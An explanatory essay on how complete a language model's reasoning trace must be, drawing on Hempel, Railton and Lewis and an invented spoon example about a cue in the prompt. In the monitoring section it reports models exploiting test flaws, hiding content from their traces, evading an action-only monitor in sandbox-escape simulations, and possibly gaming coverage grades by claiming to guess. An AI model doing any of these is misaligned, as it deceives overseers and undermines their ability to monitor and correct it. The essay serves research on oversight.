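# How complete must a model's reasoning trace be? Answers from the philosophy of explanation

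## What is a reasoning trace, and what could it leave out?

A language model is a program that continues text. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer a question. This text is the reasoning trace, which researchers also call the chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Recent models often put special markers around the trace, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes, so software can easily separate it from the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) points out that some companies show their users only a summary of the trace.

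People tend to read a reasoning trace as an explanation of why the model gave its answer. A trace is too short to include everything that produced the answer, and few readers would want it all. Some omissions must therefore be harmless, though others presumably are not. To tell them apart, we need a standard for what an explanation may leave out. Philosophers of science have proposed several, mostly without language models in mind.

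### How a model writes a trace

A model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training and then normally leave fixed. To produce one token, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which combines them using the weights. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every new text. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary.

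The program then draws one token at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text. Both the trace and the answer come about this way. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the process in two stages: for a question x, the model M draws a trace c from the distribution M(· | x), and then an answer y from M(· | x, c). It follows that the overall chance of an answer is an average across all the traces the model might have written, each weighted by its own probability:

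P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(y | x, c), summing over every possible trace c.

Developers can adjust how random the draw is. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities beforehand. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each probability and rescales the results, so a split of 0.70 to 0.30 becomes about 0.84 to 0.16. Nucleus sampling discards unlikely tokens. At a setting of 0.9, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9 and drops the rest. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces for each question from Meta's Llama models, they used a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus of 0.9. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one, so the same question should give the same trace every time.

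### A cause of the answer and a report of it

Each token a model produces becomes part of the text it reads when producing the next one. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) accordingly describes a trace as hidden computation put into a public form that later computation can, but need not, use. So the trace could be a cause of the answer.

For hard problems, a model probably has to use its reasoning trace as working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a later layer can reach the earlier layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. A long enough chain of successive steps must therefore pass through the text.

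The length of problem that models can solve without writing out their reasoning has grown quickly, though. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models answer mathematics problems without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

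On easier questions, a model may write a trace and make little use of it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces short at various points and asked a 175-billion-parameter model to answer from what remained (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. That model is old, but *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports something similar for nine more recent models, all fairly small. Their activations often settled on an answer at a different point from where the trace stated it, and usually the trace continued with more reasoning after the activations had settled.

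*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two possible routes to a model's answer. One runs from the prompt through the trace to the answer, and the other runs directly from the prompt to the answer. A model can use both on the same question.

Readers give the trace its other role, as a report. Most sentences in a trace are about the subject of the problem, such as triangles or metals, and don't mention the model. Someone who reads them as a report assumes that each one states a consideration that helped produce the answer. Training does little to guarantee this. Developers who train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning usually reward it for the final answer, so the trace improves only to the extent that it helps the model reach that answer, as Korbak and colleagues note. A trace that is useful to the model can still be a poor report. In *A minimal probe of task modeling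 in language models*, 434 of the 697 traces that ended in a wrong answer contained no reasoning from which a reader could derive the number the model gave.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace matches the process that produced the answer. The term predates reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) used it for how accurately an interpretation reflects a model's true reasoning process, and contrasted it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. They worried that a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend alongside a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also considered strict faithfulness a "unicorn", because an interpretation approximates the process it describes and so loses information by definition.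 They therefore wanted researchers to grade faithfulness by degree instead of sorting interpretations into faithful and unfaithful.

Completeness is the degree to which a trace includes what an explanation of the answer ought to include, under a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because researchers who study traces apply different ones. Barez and colleagues say a trace should disclose all the critical causal aspects of the conclusion, but need not put every internal computation into words. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that, in practice, a trace has enough detail if an outside observer can use it to reproduce the model's prediction.

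A third standard is "coverage", which Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) define in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A trace has full coverage if someone with the user's expertise could follow it to the same output without adding any non-trivial step. A second model grades each trace from 0, if it has none of the necessary steps, to 4, if it has all of them. Five reasoning models from 2025 averaged between 95% and 99% of the maximum on hard questions that they had answered correctly. But coverage measures only what a reader needs to reach the answer, so a trace could contain a flawless derivation and still omit whatever first led the model to favour that answer. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge this limit and distinguish coverage from faithfulness, which they think nobody can measure directly until researchers can read a model's internal computation as a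 reasoning process.

A trace is unfaithful when it misstates how the model reached its answer. For example, it may present a sum as the source of the 30 cm when the model recalled the figure from memory. A trace is incomplete when it leaves out something that belongs in it, even if every sentence in it is true. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways models mislead people, lists the two failures separately, as fabrication and omission.

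Researchers disagree about whether a faithful trace must be complete. Barez and colleagues count completeness among the conditions of faithfulness, whereas Zaman and Srivastava treat incompleteness as a different and milder fault. The choice affects how one interprets experiments with cues, which are pieces of text that researchers place in a prompt to push the model towards a certain answer. Both sides accept that some loss is unavoidable. A network does many things at once, while a trace is a single sequence of words. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model given 24 ÷ 3 may recall the result, recognise the eight times table and work out the division in parallel. Its trace will usually describe only one of these.

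### Why supervisors read the steps

Someone who supervises a model can check its answers, its steps or both. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) separates the correctness of an answer from the validity of its derivation, because a model can reach the right answer through a trace that does not support it. Checking answers alone is also of limited use when the supervisor does not know the right one or is worried about what the model is trying to do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things monitoring should catch.

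AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically supervise an AI system by having another one review both its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* explains that OpenAI looks for warning signs in traces both during training and after release. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have often said so openly in their traces, in phrases like "Let's hack", which Korbak and colleagues quote.

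A monitor that sees only actions has less to go on. AISI ran simulations in which models tried to get out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions and did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models, as 凤凰网科技 reported. (This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs.)

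Reading the trace helps only if it contains the relevant information. A supervisor can check every line, find each one true, and still learn nothing about what the model left out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring a trace can fail: the trace lacks the information, a reader cannot follow it, or the monitor misjudges a clear trace. It treats missing information as particularly serious, because a trace that adds nothing to the prompt cannot help any monitor, however good.

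This problem seems to be growing. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their traces when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI has relied on traces for monitoring so far, but in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) it expects this to get harder as models become more intelligent.

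Researchers rely on traces too. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that involve chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

Any sensible demand for completeness has to be selective, because traces that included everything would be far too long for a supervisor to check, and most of the added detail would be of no interest. Principles of selection are easier to compare on one small case than on real traces, where no one knows everything that went into the answer.

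### The spoon case

The case is an invented one, and so are its numbers. Someone asks a model which spoon will get hot soonest in a cup of tea, and offers four options: wood, steel, silver and plastic. The model answers silver, which is correct, and gives steel a probability of 0.10. The same person then asks again with one more line in the prompt: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is steel." (Zaman and Srivastava used a line of this form in real experiments.) Now the probability of steel is 0.70, and steel is the answer the model gives. The trace reads:

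> Metals conduct heat well. Steel is a metal used in cookware. So the answer is steel.

Neither the professor nor silver appears in it. Both probabilities are averages over all the traces the model might write, as in the formula above. If the person asked the model the question ten times with the professor's line included, and the model wrote a new trace each time, about seven of the answers would be steel.

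Eight things that bear on this answer are missing from the trace:

1. The professor's remark, which raised the probability of steel from 0.10 to 0.70.
2. The fact that silver conducts heat better than steel.
3. The meaning of "conduct", which is that heat passes through the material, in this case from the tea up into the handle.
4. The rule of inference that takes a reader from "metals conduct heat well" and "steel is a metal" to "steel conducts heat well".
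5. The internal operations, meaning all the arithmetic on weights and activations that turned the prompt into probabilities, once for every token.
6. The random draw. With steel at 0.70, the same model and the same prompt would have led to a different answer about three times in ten.
7. The training data, which gave the weights their values, and with them whatever tendency the model has to go along with professors.
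8. The electricity supply, without which the computer would have produced no answer at all.

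## What would a complete explanation of a model's answer contain?

The list of eight missing items could easily have been longer. Philosophers have described in some detail what a complete explanation would look like. They wanted a standard with which to compare the short explanations people actually give, and did not expect anyone to write out a complete one.

### Everyday explanations as shortened deductions

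If someone asks why a lump of butter melted, "I put it in a hot frying pan" is normally enough. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), Hempel called such answers elliptical and wrote that they are incomplete "in a rather harmless sense". The speaker leaves out a law about butter and heat, and perhaps some facts about the pan, because the listener takes them for granted. Adding them back turns the answer into a deduction: butter melts above a certain temperature, this butter was in a pan hotter than that, so it melted.

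The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the conditions the full deduction must meet. What is being explained must follow logically from true premises, and at least one premise must be a law of nature without which the argument would be invalid. A calculation of where Mars will be next month, from Newton's laws and the masses, positions and velocities of Mars and the sun, meets these conditions.

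Hempel compared his model of explanation with the logician's definition of a proof, in which every step has to appear. Logicians know that working mathematicians skip steps. The definition gives critics a way to ask whether the author could restore what is missing, and usually the author could. But some mathematicians thought they had proved Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates, and nothing could have filled the gaps in their arguments.

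Some explanations are incomplete even after we add everything the speaker took for granted. One September, Freud noticed he had written "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes. He was just back from holiday and short of patients, and one patient had written that she would arrive on 20 October. He explained the slip as a wish that the day had already come. Even if it were a law that slips of the pen express strong wishes, it would follow only that Freud would make some slip expressing this wish, and he could have done that in many other ways. Hempel called this a partial explanation, because it accounts for a broader fact than the one it was meant to explain.

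The spoon trace has much the same fault. Its reasons are that metals conduct heat well and that steel is a metal. If we also assume that the model picks a spoon it classes as a good conductor, we can deduce that it will pick a metal one. But silver is a metal too, so the trace doesn't explain why the model chose steel, unless the remark about cookware is meant to.

Hempel also thought that two common demands for completeness were confused. The first is to explain an event in every respect. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 had endlessly many aspects, from the temperature at each point in the lava to the later display of victims' remains in a Naples museum. We can explain only a fact that a sentence states, such as the fact that the eruption killed more than 1,000 people in Pompeii. For the same reason, nobody can explain "the model's response" as a whole, only a fact about it, such as the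 fact that the model answered "steel". The second demand is for explanatory closure, where every fact and law in the explanation has its own explanation. This leads to an infinite regress, and Hempel thought that asking for it showed a misunderstanding of what explanation is.

A well-known objection to Hempel's model comes from Michael Scriven. Someone says that an inkwell tipped over because their knee hit the desk. This explains the spill, although the sentence contains no law and the speaker may not know one. Hempel replied that such a statement implies that some law connects the two events. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) agreed that laws would be central to a full explanation. But he argued that a remark about a knee can explain the spill without implying any law, as long as it gives the listener some true information about what the full explanation contains.

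### The ideal explanatory text

Railton first worked this out for events that happen by chance, such as radioactive decay. Hempel had accepted statistical explanations of single events only if they made the event highly probable. *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (Railton, 1978) argues against this requirement. If a truly random wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black, then on Hempel's view we can explain why it stopped on red but could never explain why it stopped on black, although the same process produces both results.

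Railton's own schema has five parts. Here they are for a nucleus of uranium-238 that emitted an alpha particle during an interval of length t:

1. A derivation of a probabilistic law from physical theory, with an account of the mechanism. Quantum mechanics shows how the particle can get through an energy barrier that it could never cross under classical physics.
2. The law, which has the form "anything that is F has probability r of being G". Every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of emitting an alpha particle during any interval of length t, unless outside radiation disturbs it. (The decay constant, λ, is a fixed number for each kind of nucleus.)
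3. The conditions. This was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no radiation disturbed it.
4. The probability that follows from the law and the conditions. This nucleus had a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of emitting a particle.
5. A note, in parentheses, that it did emit one.

The deduction proves only that the event had a certain probability. The note at the end does not follow from the deduction, and Railton thinks it shouldn't. If we could deduce the event from earlier conditions, it would not have happened by chance.

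A factor can belong in such an explanation even if it made the event less likely. Railton imagines someone spraying milkweed with a herbicide that cuts a healthy plant's chance of surviving the next 24 hours from 0.9999 to 0.05. One of the plants survives. To explain its survival, we should say that the spray left it with a 0.05 chance and that it survived by luck. Likewise, if the model in the spoon case had answered silver despite the professor's line, a full explanation of the answer would still include that line, even though it made silver less likely.

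Railton describes an ideal explanatory text for events with ordinary causes. It gives a law-based account of every event in the causal network that led to the event being explained, and of every link between those events, with all the mechanisms and the derivations of all the laws. The text is closed under causal dependence, so if it includes an event, it also includes whatever that event depended on. It is also closed under reduction, so it contains the lower-level theories that account for higher-level ones, as the motion of molecules accounts for heat. Finally, it is closed under supervenience. Facts of one kind supervene on facts of another if the first cannot differ unless the second do, as the picture on a screen cannot change unless some pixel does. The text therefore covers every level of description. If time had no beginning, or is infinitely divisible, the text is infinitely long.

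Railton's text is allowed to stop somewhere, unlike the explanatory closure that Hempel dismissed. Current physics doesn't explain why there is no negative gravity, for example, so a text based on it contains no explanation either. Nor does anyone have to write the text. According to Railton, scientists want to be able, in principle, to produce any part of it. They divide up the work. A chemist may not care where the reagents came from, but a geologist can explain how those substances spread over the earth's surface, and a cosmologist can explain how they came to exist. If there is some part of the text, at any level, that we could not fill in even in principle, we do not completely understand the event.

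Actual explanations are better or worse according to how much explanatory information they carry. (Railton owed this phrase to David Lewis, who advised him on his dissertation and had his own notion of the "whole explanation" of an event.) Imagine someone who understands every term in the ideal text but does not know what is in it. A statement carries explanatory information if it reduces this person's uncertainty, by enabling them to answer questions about the text correctly. Railton draws no line between explanations and other statements. He arranges his examples along a continuum, here from least to most explanatory:

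| Explanation | Information about the ideal text |
|---|---|
| A muon (a short-lived particle) decayed because it was unstable | The decay came from a disposition of the muon and not from, say, a collision |
| A Geiger counter is clicking because the rock nearby contains uranium | One central cause, but nothing about radioactivity or how the counter works |
| A lobster is blue because of a very rare random mutation | The kind of chance process, and a rough idea of the probability |
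| A milkweed plant had a 0.05 chance of surviving the spray, and survived | An important factor and an exact probability |
| The account of the uranium nucleus given above | The law, and an outline of its derivation |
| A full treatment in a physics textbook | Detailed derivations and mechanisms |

Explanations of the spoon answer fit on the same scale. "Something in the prompt made the model answer steel" would rank near the muon example. "The model answered steel because the prompt mentioned a professor who favoured steel" is closer to the Geiger counter example, and "the professor's line raised the probability of steel from 0.10 to 0.70" is about level with the milkweed example. An account of how the weights turned that line into a preference for steel would rank higher still.

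The trace itself is harder to place. It carries explanatory information only if we read it as a report of how the model reached its answer. If the model reached steel partly by thinking that steel is a metal and metals conduct heat, the trace belongs somewhere above zero. But the model may have settled on steel as soon as it processed the professor's line and produced the reasons afterwards. A reader who trusted the trace would then give wrong answers about the ideal text, and would have been better off without it.

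### The text for one run of a model

Scientists usually have to piece together the ideal text from incomplete evidence. But for a single run of a language model, described only as arithmetic, the text is finite and the developers can record nearly all of it. The program, weights and prompt are files, and an engineer can save every intermediate result.

The record would be very large. Take a model with 70 billion weights that writes a trace of 500 tokens. To produce one token, it uses each weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition. The number of operations for the whole trace is therefore about

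2 × 70,000,000,000 × 500 = 7 × 10¹³.

(This leaves out processing the prompt and relating the tokens to one another, so the true figure is somewhat higher.) Reading the record at one operation per second would take more than two million years.

The trace is tiny by comparison. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Picking one token takes log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 500-token trace can therefore hold at most about 8,500 bits, and ordinary text holds fewer because many of its words are predictable. The model performs more than eight billion operations for every bit of the trace. The spoon trace, at around 20 tokens, can hold at most about 340 bits.

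Someone who has the weights, the prompt and the trace can recover the whole record by feeding the text back into the model and recomputing every activation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. This works just as well when every sentence in the trace is false, so it is no evidence that the trace is a good report.

Even a full record of the arithmetic in a run would be only part of Railton's text. Because the text is closed under causal dependence, it must also include the training data that shaped the weights, the people who wrote that data, whatever led them to write it, and the electricity supply. It is also closed under reduction, so it must include the electronics of the chips.

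The more interesting gap is at the higher levels. A supervisor with the complete record for the spoon case might want to know whether the professor's line mattered. The supervisor can look up any activation at any token, but no entry is labelled "deference to professors". Running the model again without the line lowers the probability of steel to 0.10, which shows that the line made a difference. But this information comes from a new run, not from the record, and it doesn't show how the line had its effect. The model might defer to professors, or it might favour any option that the prompt mentions twice. These possibilities lead to quite different expectations about how the model will respond to the next prompt.

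Railton made a similar point about the weather. We can predict a storm from a falling barometer, and we understand more when we learn that the barometer tracks atmospheric pressure and that bad weather follows when pressure falls. But we still don't know why the weather turns bad until someone describes how falling pressure causes it. The supervisor's problem is slightly different, because the record describes the mechanism in complete detail at the level of arithmetic. It lacks a higher-level description of that arithmetic, such as which patterns of activation, if any, represent the professor's authority. The ideal text would include this, since it covers every level.

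It is hard to get from the arithmetic to those higher levels, and Páez gives one reason in *Axe the X in XAI*. In a linear system, we can state each input's effect without mentioning the others. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. We therefore can't go through the weights one by one and write down what each contributes.

Páez also follows several philosophers who see understanding as an ability, mainly the ability to say correctly what would have happened if things had been different. A student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming and still not understand why the world is warming, because the student doesn't grasp the greenhouse effect that connects the two. By this test, the supervisor with the record doesn't understand much. The record covers only one run, so the supervisor has to query the model again to answer almost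 any question about a different prompt. Engineers can already produce any part of the ideal text at the level of arithmetic, which is more than geologists can do for the click of a Geiger counter. But they can produce much less of it at the level at which people ask questions about professors and spoons.

### The random draw

The sixth item missing from the spoon trace is the random draw. We might ask why it came out as steel and not another option. If the draw were a true chance event, Railton would reject the question. Even the ideal text gives no reason why a chance process had one outcome and not another, because there is no such reason. Omitting one would then hardly be a flaw in the trace.

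However, the programs that run language models don't usually draw by chance in this sense. They use a pseudorandom number generator, which starts from a number called the seed and computes a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series. Suppose, for simplicity, that one draw settled the answer to the spoon question and that the generator produced 0.42. The program assigns the range from 0 to 0.70 to steel and the rest to the other options, so it picks steel. If the number had been 0.83, it would have picked something else. So there is a reason why the answer was steel on this occasion, and that reason belongs in the ideal text.

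We can also use the seed to determine whether the professor's line changed this particular answer. Without that line, steel would have had only the range from 0 to 0.10, so the draw of 0.42 would have produced a different answer. With a draw of 0.05, the model would have answered steel with or without the line. If the draws are spread evenly, this is true of one in seven of the steel answers (0.10 ÷ 0.70), but we cannot identify which ones from the probabilities alone.

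"If something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance," Railton wrote in 1978, referring to things like roulette wheels. So "steel had a 0.70 chance and came up" is not a probabilistic explanation in his sense. But in 1981 he found another use for such figures. Classical physics treats a gas as a huge number of molecules that move by deterministic laws, yet it explains the gas's behaviour by averages over possible arrangements of the molecules. The ideal text for a given gas would follow each molecule and contain no probabilities. The averages still carry information about that text, because they show that nearly any starting arrangement would have led to the same result. Railton compares this to learning that a world war would have broken out even if no bomb had gone off in Sarajevo.

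On this reading, the 0.70 means that about seven in ten seeds lead to steel, so it measures how much the answer depended on the seed. At 0.99, the seed would hardly have mattered.

We should also distinguish questions about one run from questions about the pattern across many runs. The philosopher Robert Batterman argued that Railton's theory cannot explain patterns. His example is a game in which a player repeatedly rolls a three-sided die and, after each roll, marks the point halfway between the last point and one corner of a triangle. Almost every game produces the same intricate figure. An ideal text that followed each roll would explain how one drawing came about, but not why nearly all of them look alike. Cohnitz, in *Explanations are like salted peanuts*, replies that these are two different things to explain, and that the schemas Batterman criticises were meant only for particular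 facts. A regularity needs its own explanation, which derives it from more general regularities.

This seems right, and it is useful for the spoon case. We need the seed to explain why the model answered steel on this occasion, but not to explain why it answers steel about seven times in ten. The explanation of that pattern will be mainly about the professor's line and the weights. A supervisor will usually care more about the pattern, since it bears on what the model will do next time.

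Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, goes further and denies that a probability ever explains a single outcome. The way a coin is made and tossed can explain why it has a certain probability of landing heads, but not why it landed heads on a particular toss, however high that probability was. For Woodward, to explain something is to show what it depends on. By that standard, the professor's line explains why the probability of steel rose from 0.10 to 0.70, but explaining the answer takes both the line and the seed. Railton would presumably want the seed as well, so the disagreement makes little difference for ordinary random number generators. It would matter if a program took its random numbers from a quantum process, because Railton would then accept the probability, the theory behind it and a note of the outcome as a full explanation of the answer,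 while Woodward would hold that the answer had no explanation.

### Objections to the ideal text

Railton admits that he has no theory of the information he relies on. Information theory measures how surprising a signal is, which is how we arrived at 8,500 bits for the trace, but he needs a measure of how much a statement reveals about the ideal text. "Son" and "male offspring" mean the same, but one may take more bits to transmit. A television test pattern can take up a lot of transmission capacity, yet the viewer learns almost nothing from it. Likewise, a long trace full of pointless steps has more bits than one true sentence about the professor, but may reveal less about the ideal text.

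Railton's account allows a few comparisons. A statement carries at least as much information as anything that follows from it, so "the professor's line raised the probability of steel" is at least as informative as "the professor's line or the mention of tea raised it". But in most pairs of traces, neither follows from the other. If one trace mentions the professor and omits the conductivity of silver, and another does the reverse, Railton's account doesn't determine which is more complete. This seriously limits any attempt to turn the continuum into a score.

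Another objection is that the account counts too many statements as explanations. Railton himself points out that "the relevant ideal text contains more than 100 words" would count as a very slight explanation of a radioactive decay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* adds two cases. If two things are correlated, probably one causes the other or they share a cause, so merely stating the correlation counts as a partial explanation. And if an event has no cause, saying so gives all the information there is about its ideal text, and would seem to be a perfect explanation.

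Railton accepts that correlations explain a little. He thinks the correlation between cotton fibre in the air and brown lung disease gives part of the reason why workers in cotton mills fall ill so often. He also allows remarks about word counts, at the very bottom of the continuum. That is reasonable if we only want to rank explanations, but a supervisor who has to decide whether a trace is good enough also needs a threshold, and the continuum doesn't have one. A model could write "this answer is the result of a great many multiplications" under everything it produced, and each time it would provide some explanatory information.

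The encyclopedia also questions whether the whole text is a worthwhile ideal. An explanation in economics hardly gets better as we add facts about the physics of everything involved. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, cites Railton's theory as one on which high-level explanations always explain less than microphysical ones, which matters for how much low-level detail a trace should have. Cohnitz accepts this consequence and thinks that more fundamental detail always adds explanatory value, though we stop earlier for practical reasons. Railton, too, expects people to fit what they say to the occasion, however much of the text they could produce.

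Páez raises a problem specific to neural networks in his reply to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argued in 2021 that networks are as explainable as anything else, because an explanation is still an explanation when it gets more complicated. To explain why a network put an image in a certain class, they would list all the weights and input values and deduce the output. Páez thinks their thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means the causes of the output, whether or not anyone knows them, and false if the thesis means that we can always produce a truthful text about those causes.

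Part of his case is that a list of weights is not a law, because it only summarizes particular facts and Hempel did not count such summaries as laws. This does count against Erasmus and colleagues, who treat the weights as laws. But we could instead include the weights among the conditions and look for the laws in the physics of the chips.

Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This is a problem for anyone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs, as most users do, but the developers have the weights on file and don't need to infer them.

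His best argument is that even if we had all the weights, we might be unable to connect them with features of the prompt that we have words for. If so, we can't produce the parts of the ideal text that readers of a trace care about. Railton has a partial answer. A statement can give true information about a text that nobody can write. The rise from 0.10 to 0.70 is an example, since anyone can measure it without interpreting the weights. But measurements like this can't verify every claim in a trace. A supervisor can check a claim about the professor's influence by deleting the professor's line, but has no equally simple way to check a claim about the steps by which the model got from that line to its answer.

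## What makes a partial explanation a good one?

Railton's continuum ranks explanations by how much they reveal about an ideal text, but it doesn't help a supervisor choose between two traces that omit different things. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, has a similar theory and pays more attention to how partial explanations go wrong. He argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. This history contains only the event itself, everything it depends on, everything those things depend on, and so on. One event depends on another if, without the other, it would not have happened or would have been much less probable. The professor's line made the answer "steel" much more probable, so it belongs to that answer's causal history.

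Railton's huge structure consists of arguments, while Lewis's consists of events. The eight things missing from the spoon trace include some that are not events: the meaning of "conduct", the rule of inference and the fact that silver conducts better than steel. These can enter Lewis's history only through something that happened, such as the model's processing of a sentence about silver. Lewis doesn't even count laws of nature as explanatory information, though he admits that the question is almost impossible to settle, because in practice nobody learns about causes without learning about laws.

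### Causal histories

Lewis's main example is a car crash. The road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. The crash depended on each of these, and each had causes of its own, which were also causes of the crash. Many causal chains therefore led to the crash, and some of them branched from a shared cause. The driver's recklessness, which began in childhood, led both to the drinking and to the bald tyre. Likewise, the professor's line can affect the answer both directly and through the trace.

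The chains are also dense, so even a very long description of one leaves out links. Between the blind corner and the crash, the car swerved and skidded, and the drunk driver's braking made matters worse, and those are only the most obvious stages of the last second. A language model does its arithmetic in separate steps, but there are so many that a trace that followed the influence of the professor's line from word to word would still omit nearly all of them.

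There is also no single right way to divide a history into causes, although some ways are more natural than others. We could count the baldness of the tyre as one cause, or count the baldness of its inner half and of its outer half as two. Similarly, we could count the professor's line as one cause, or count "Stanford", "professor" and the extra mention of steel separately, since each might have an effect. We therefore can't measure how complete a trace is by dividing the number of causes it mentions by the total.

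People who argue about whether the tyre, the drink or the driver's upbringing was "the cause" of the crash may agree entirely about its causal history. According to Lewis, they disagree only about which part matters for some inquiry. The history also includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother, even if nobody ever wants to hear about them. The electricity supply has a similar place in the history of "steel".

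### Kinds of explanatory information

Naming a cause is only one way to give information about a causal history. Here are five of the kinds Lewis allows, with examples about the crash and sentences a model could write about the spoons:

| Kind of information | About the crash | In a trace |
|---|---|---|
| A particular cause | The tyre was bald | "The professor's remark made steel seem more likely to me." |
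| A chain of causes | The driver swerved, so the car skidded, so it crashed | "The remark drew my attention to steel, so I looked for reasons to choose it." |
| That some cause of a certain kind exists | Something on the road made the driver swerve | "Something in the wording of the question is pushing me towards steel." |
| A structural feature | The driver kept overcorrecting, so each swerve was wider than the last | "Each reason I found for steel made me less inclined to consider silver." |
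| What was not a cause | Nobody had tampered with the brakes | "I did not compare how well steel and silver conduct heat." |

Negative information can be useful. Lewis imagines someone asking why a CIA man was present when "His Excellency" dropped dead. The answer, that it was a coincidence, rules out a plot. The sentence about not comparing steel and silver is useful in the same way, because many readers would assume that the model had compared them. Emmons and colleagues likewise give full marks for coverage to a trace that reports a random guess on a multiple-choice question, since there was no reasoning to include. They warn that a model could exploit this rule by reasoning badly and then claiming to have guessed.

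Lewis thinks even a notoriously empty explanation has some content. For example, a doctor might say that opium put a patient to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. This at least rules out the possibility that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each customer a real sleeping drug. In a reasoning trace, "Steel seemed the best answer" would be about as informative.

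### Seven ways to explain badly

Lewis lists seven ways an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory. The spoon trace has most of these faults, at least for some readers.

1. The information is false. This is a matter of degree, since parts of it may be true. Read as a report, the trace implies that the model chose steel because metals conduct heat well. That is false if the model had already settled on steel, and partly true if both the metals and the professor played a role. (The answer is also wrong, but a model can report bad reasoning accurately.)
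2. There is too little information, or it leaves open possibilities that are too different from one another. Even if the trace is true as far as it goes, the model might defer to professors or simply associate steel with kitchens.
3. The information is correct only by luck, because the explainer had no good reason to believe it. Perhaps the model would have written the same sentences about metals however it had arrived at steel.
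4. It is stale news. Most people who ask about spoons already know that metals conduct heat and that steel is a metal.
5. It is not what the recipient wants to know. A supervisor may be wondering whether the model gives in to authority, and the trace is about metals.
6. The recipient has trouble taking it in, because there is too much of it, or it is a jumble, or it is unconvincing. The spoon trace is short and clear, so it avoids this fault. Ten pages on the chemistry of spoons, with one sentence about the professor on page six, would not.
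7. It leaves the recipient's mistakes uncorrected. A user who thinks the model ignores other people's opinions will still think so after reading the trace.

Lewis points out that these faults can also occur in other kinds of description, such as an account of Melbourne's rail and tram network. He concludes, "There is no special subject: pragmatics of explanation." Pragmatics is the study of how context and purpose affect communication. We could then judge a trace as we would a tram map, by whether it is accurate and whether the person using it can find what they need.

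### Why one score is not enough

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether the professor's line affected the answer. Each of these sentences has one serious fault:

- "I ignored the professor and compared the conductivity of all four materials." This is detailed and relevant, but false.
- "Something in the prompt pushed me towards steel." This is true and relevant, but thin.
- "The professor's line raised the probability of steel from 0.10 to 0.70." This is true and precise, but stale if the supervisor has just measured the rise.
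- "My training data included a great many chemistry textbooks." This may be true and new to the supervisor, but it answers a different question.

If all four got half marks for faithfulness, the scores wouldn't show what to fix. A model that invents comparisons needs different training from one that is merely vague. The sentence with the probabilities doesn't need correcting, but it would suit a different reader.

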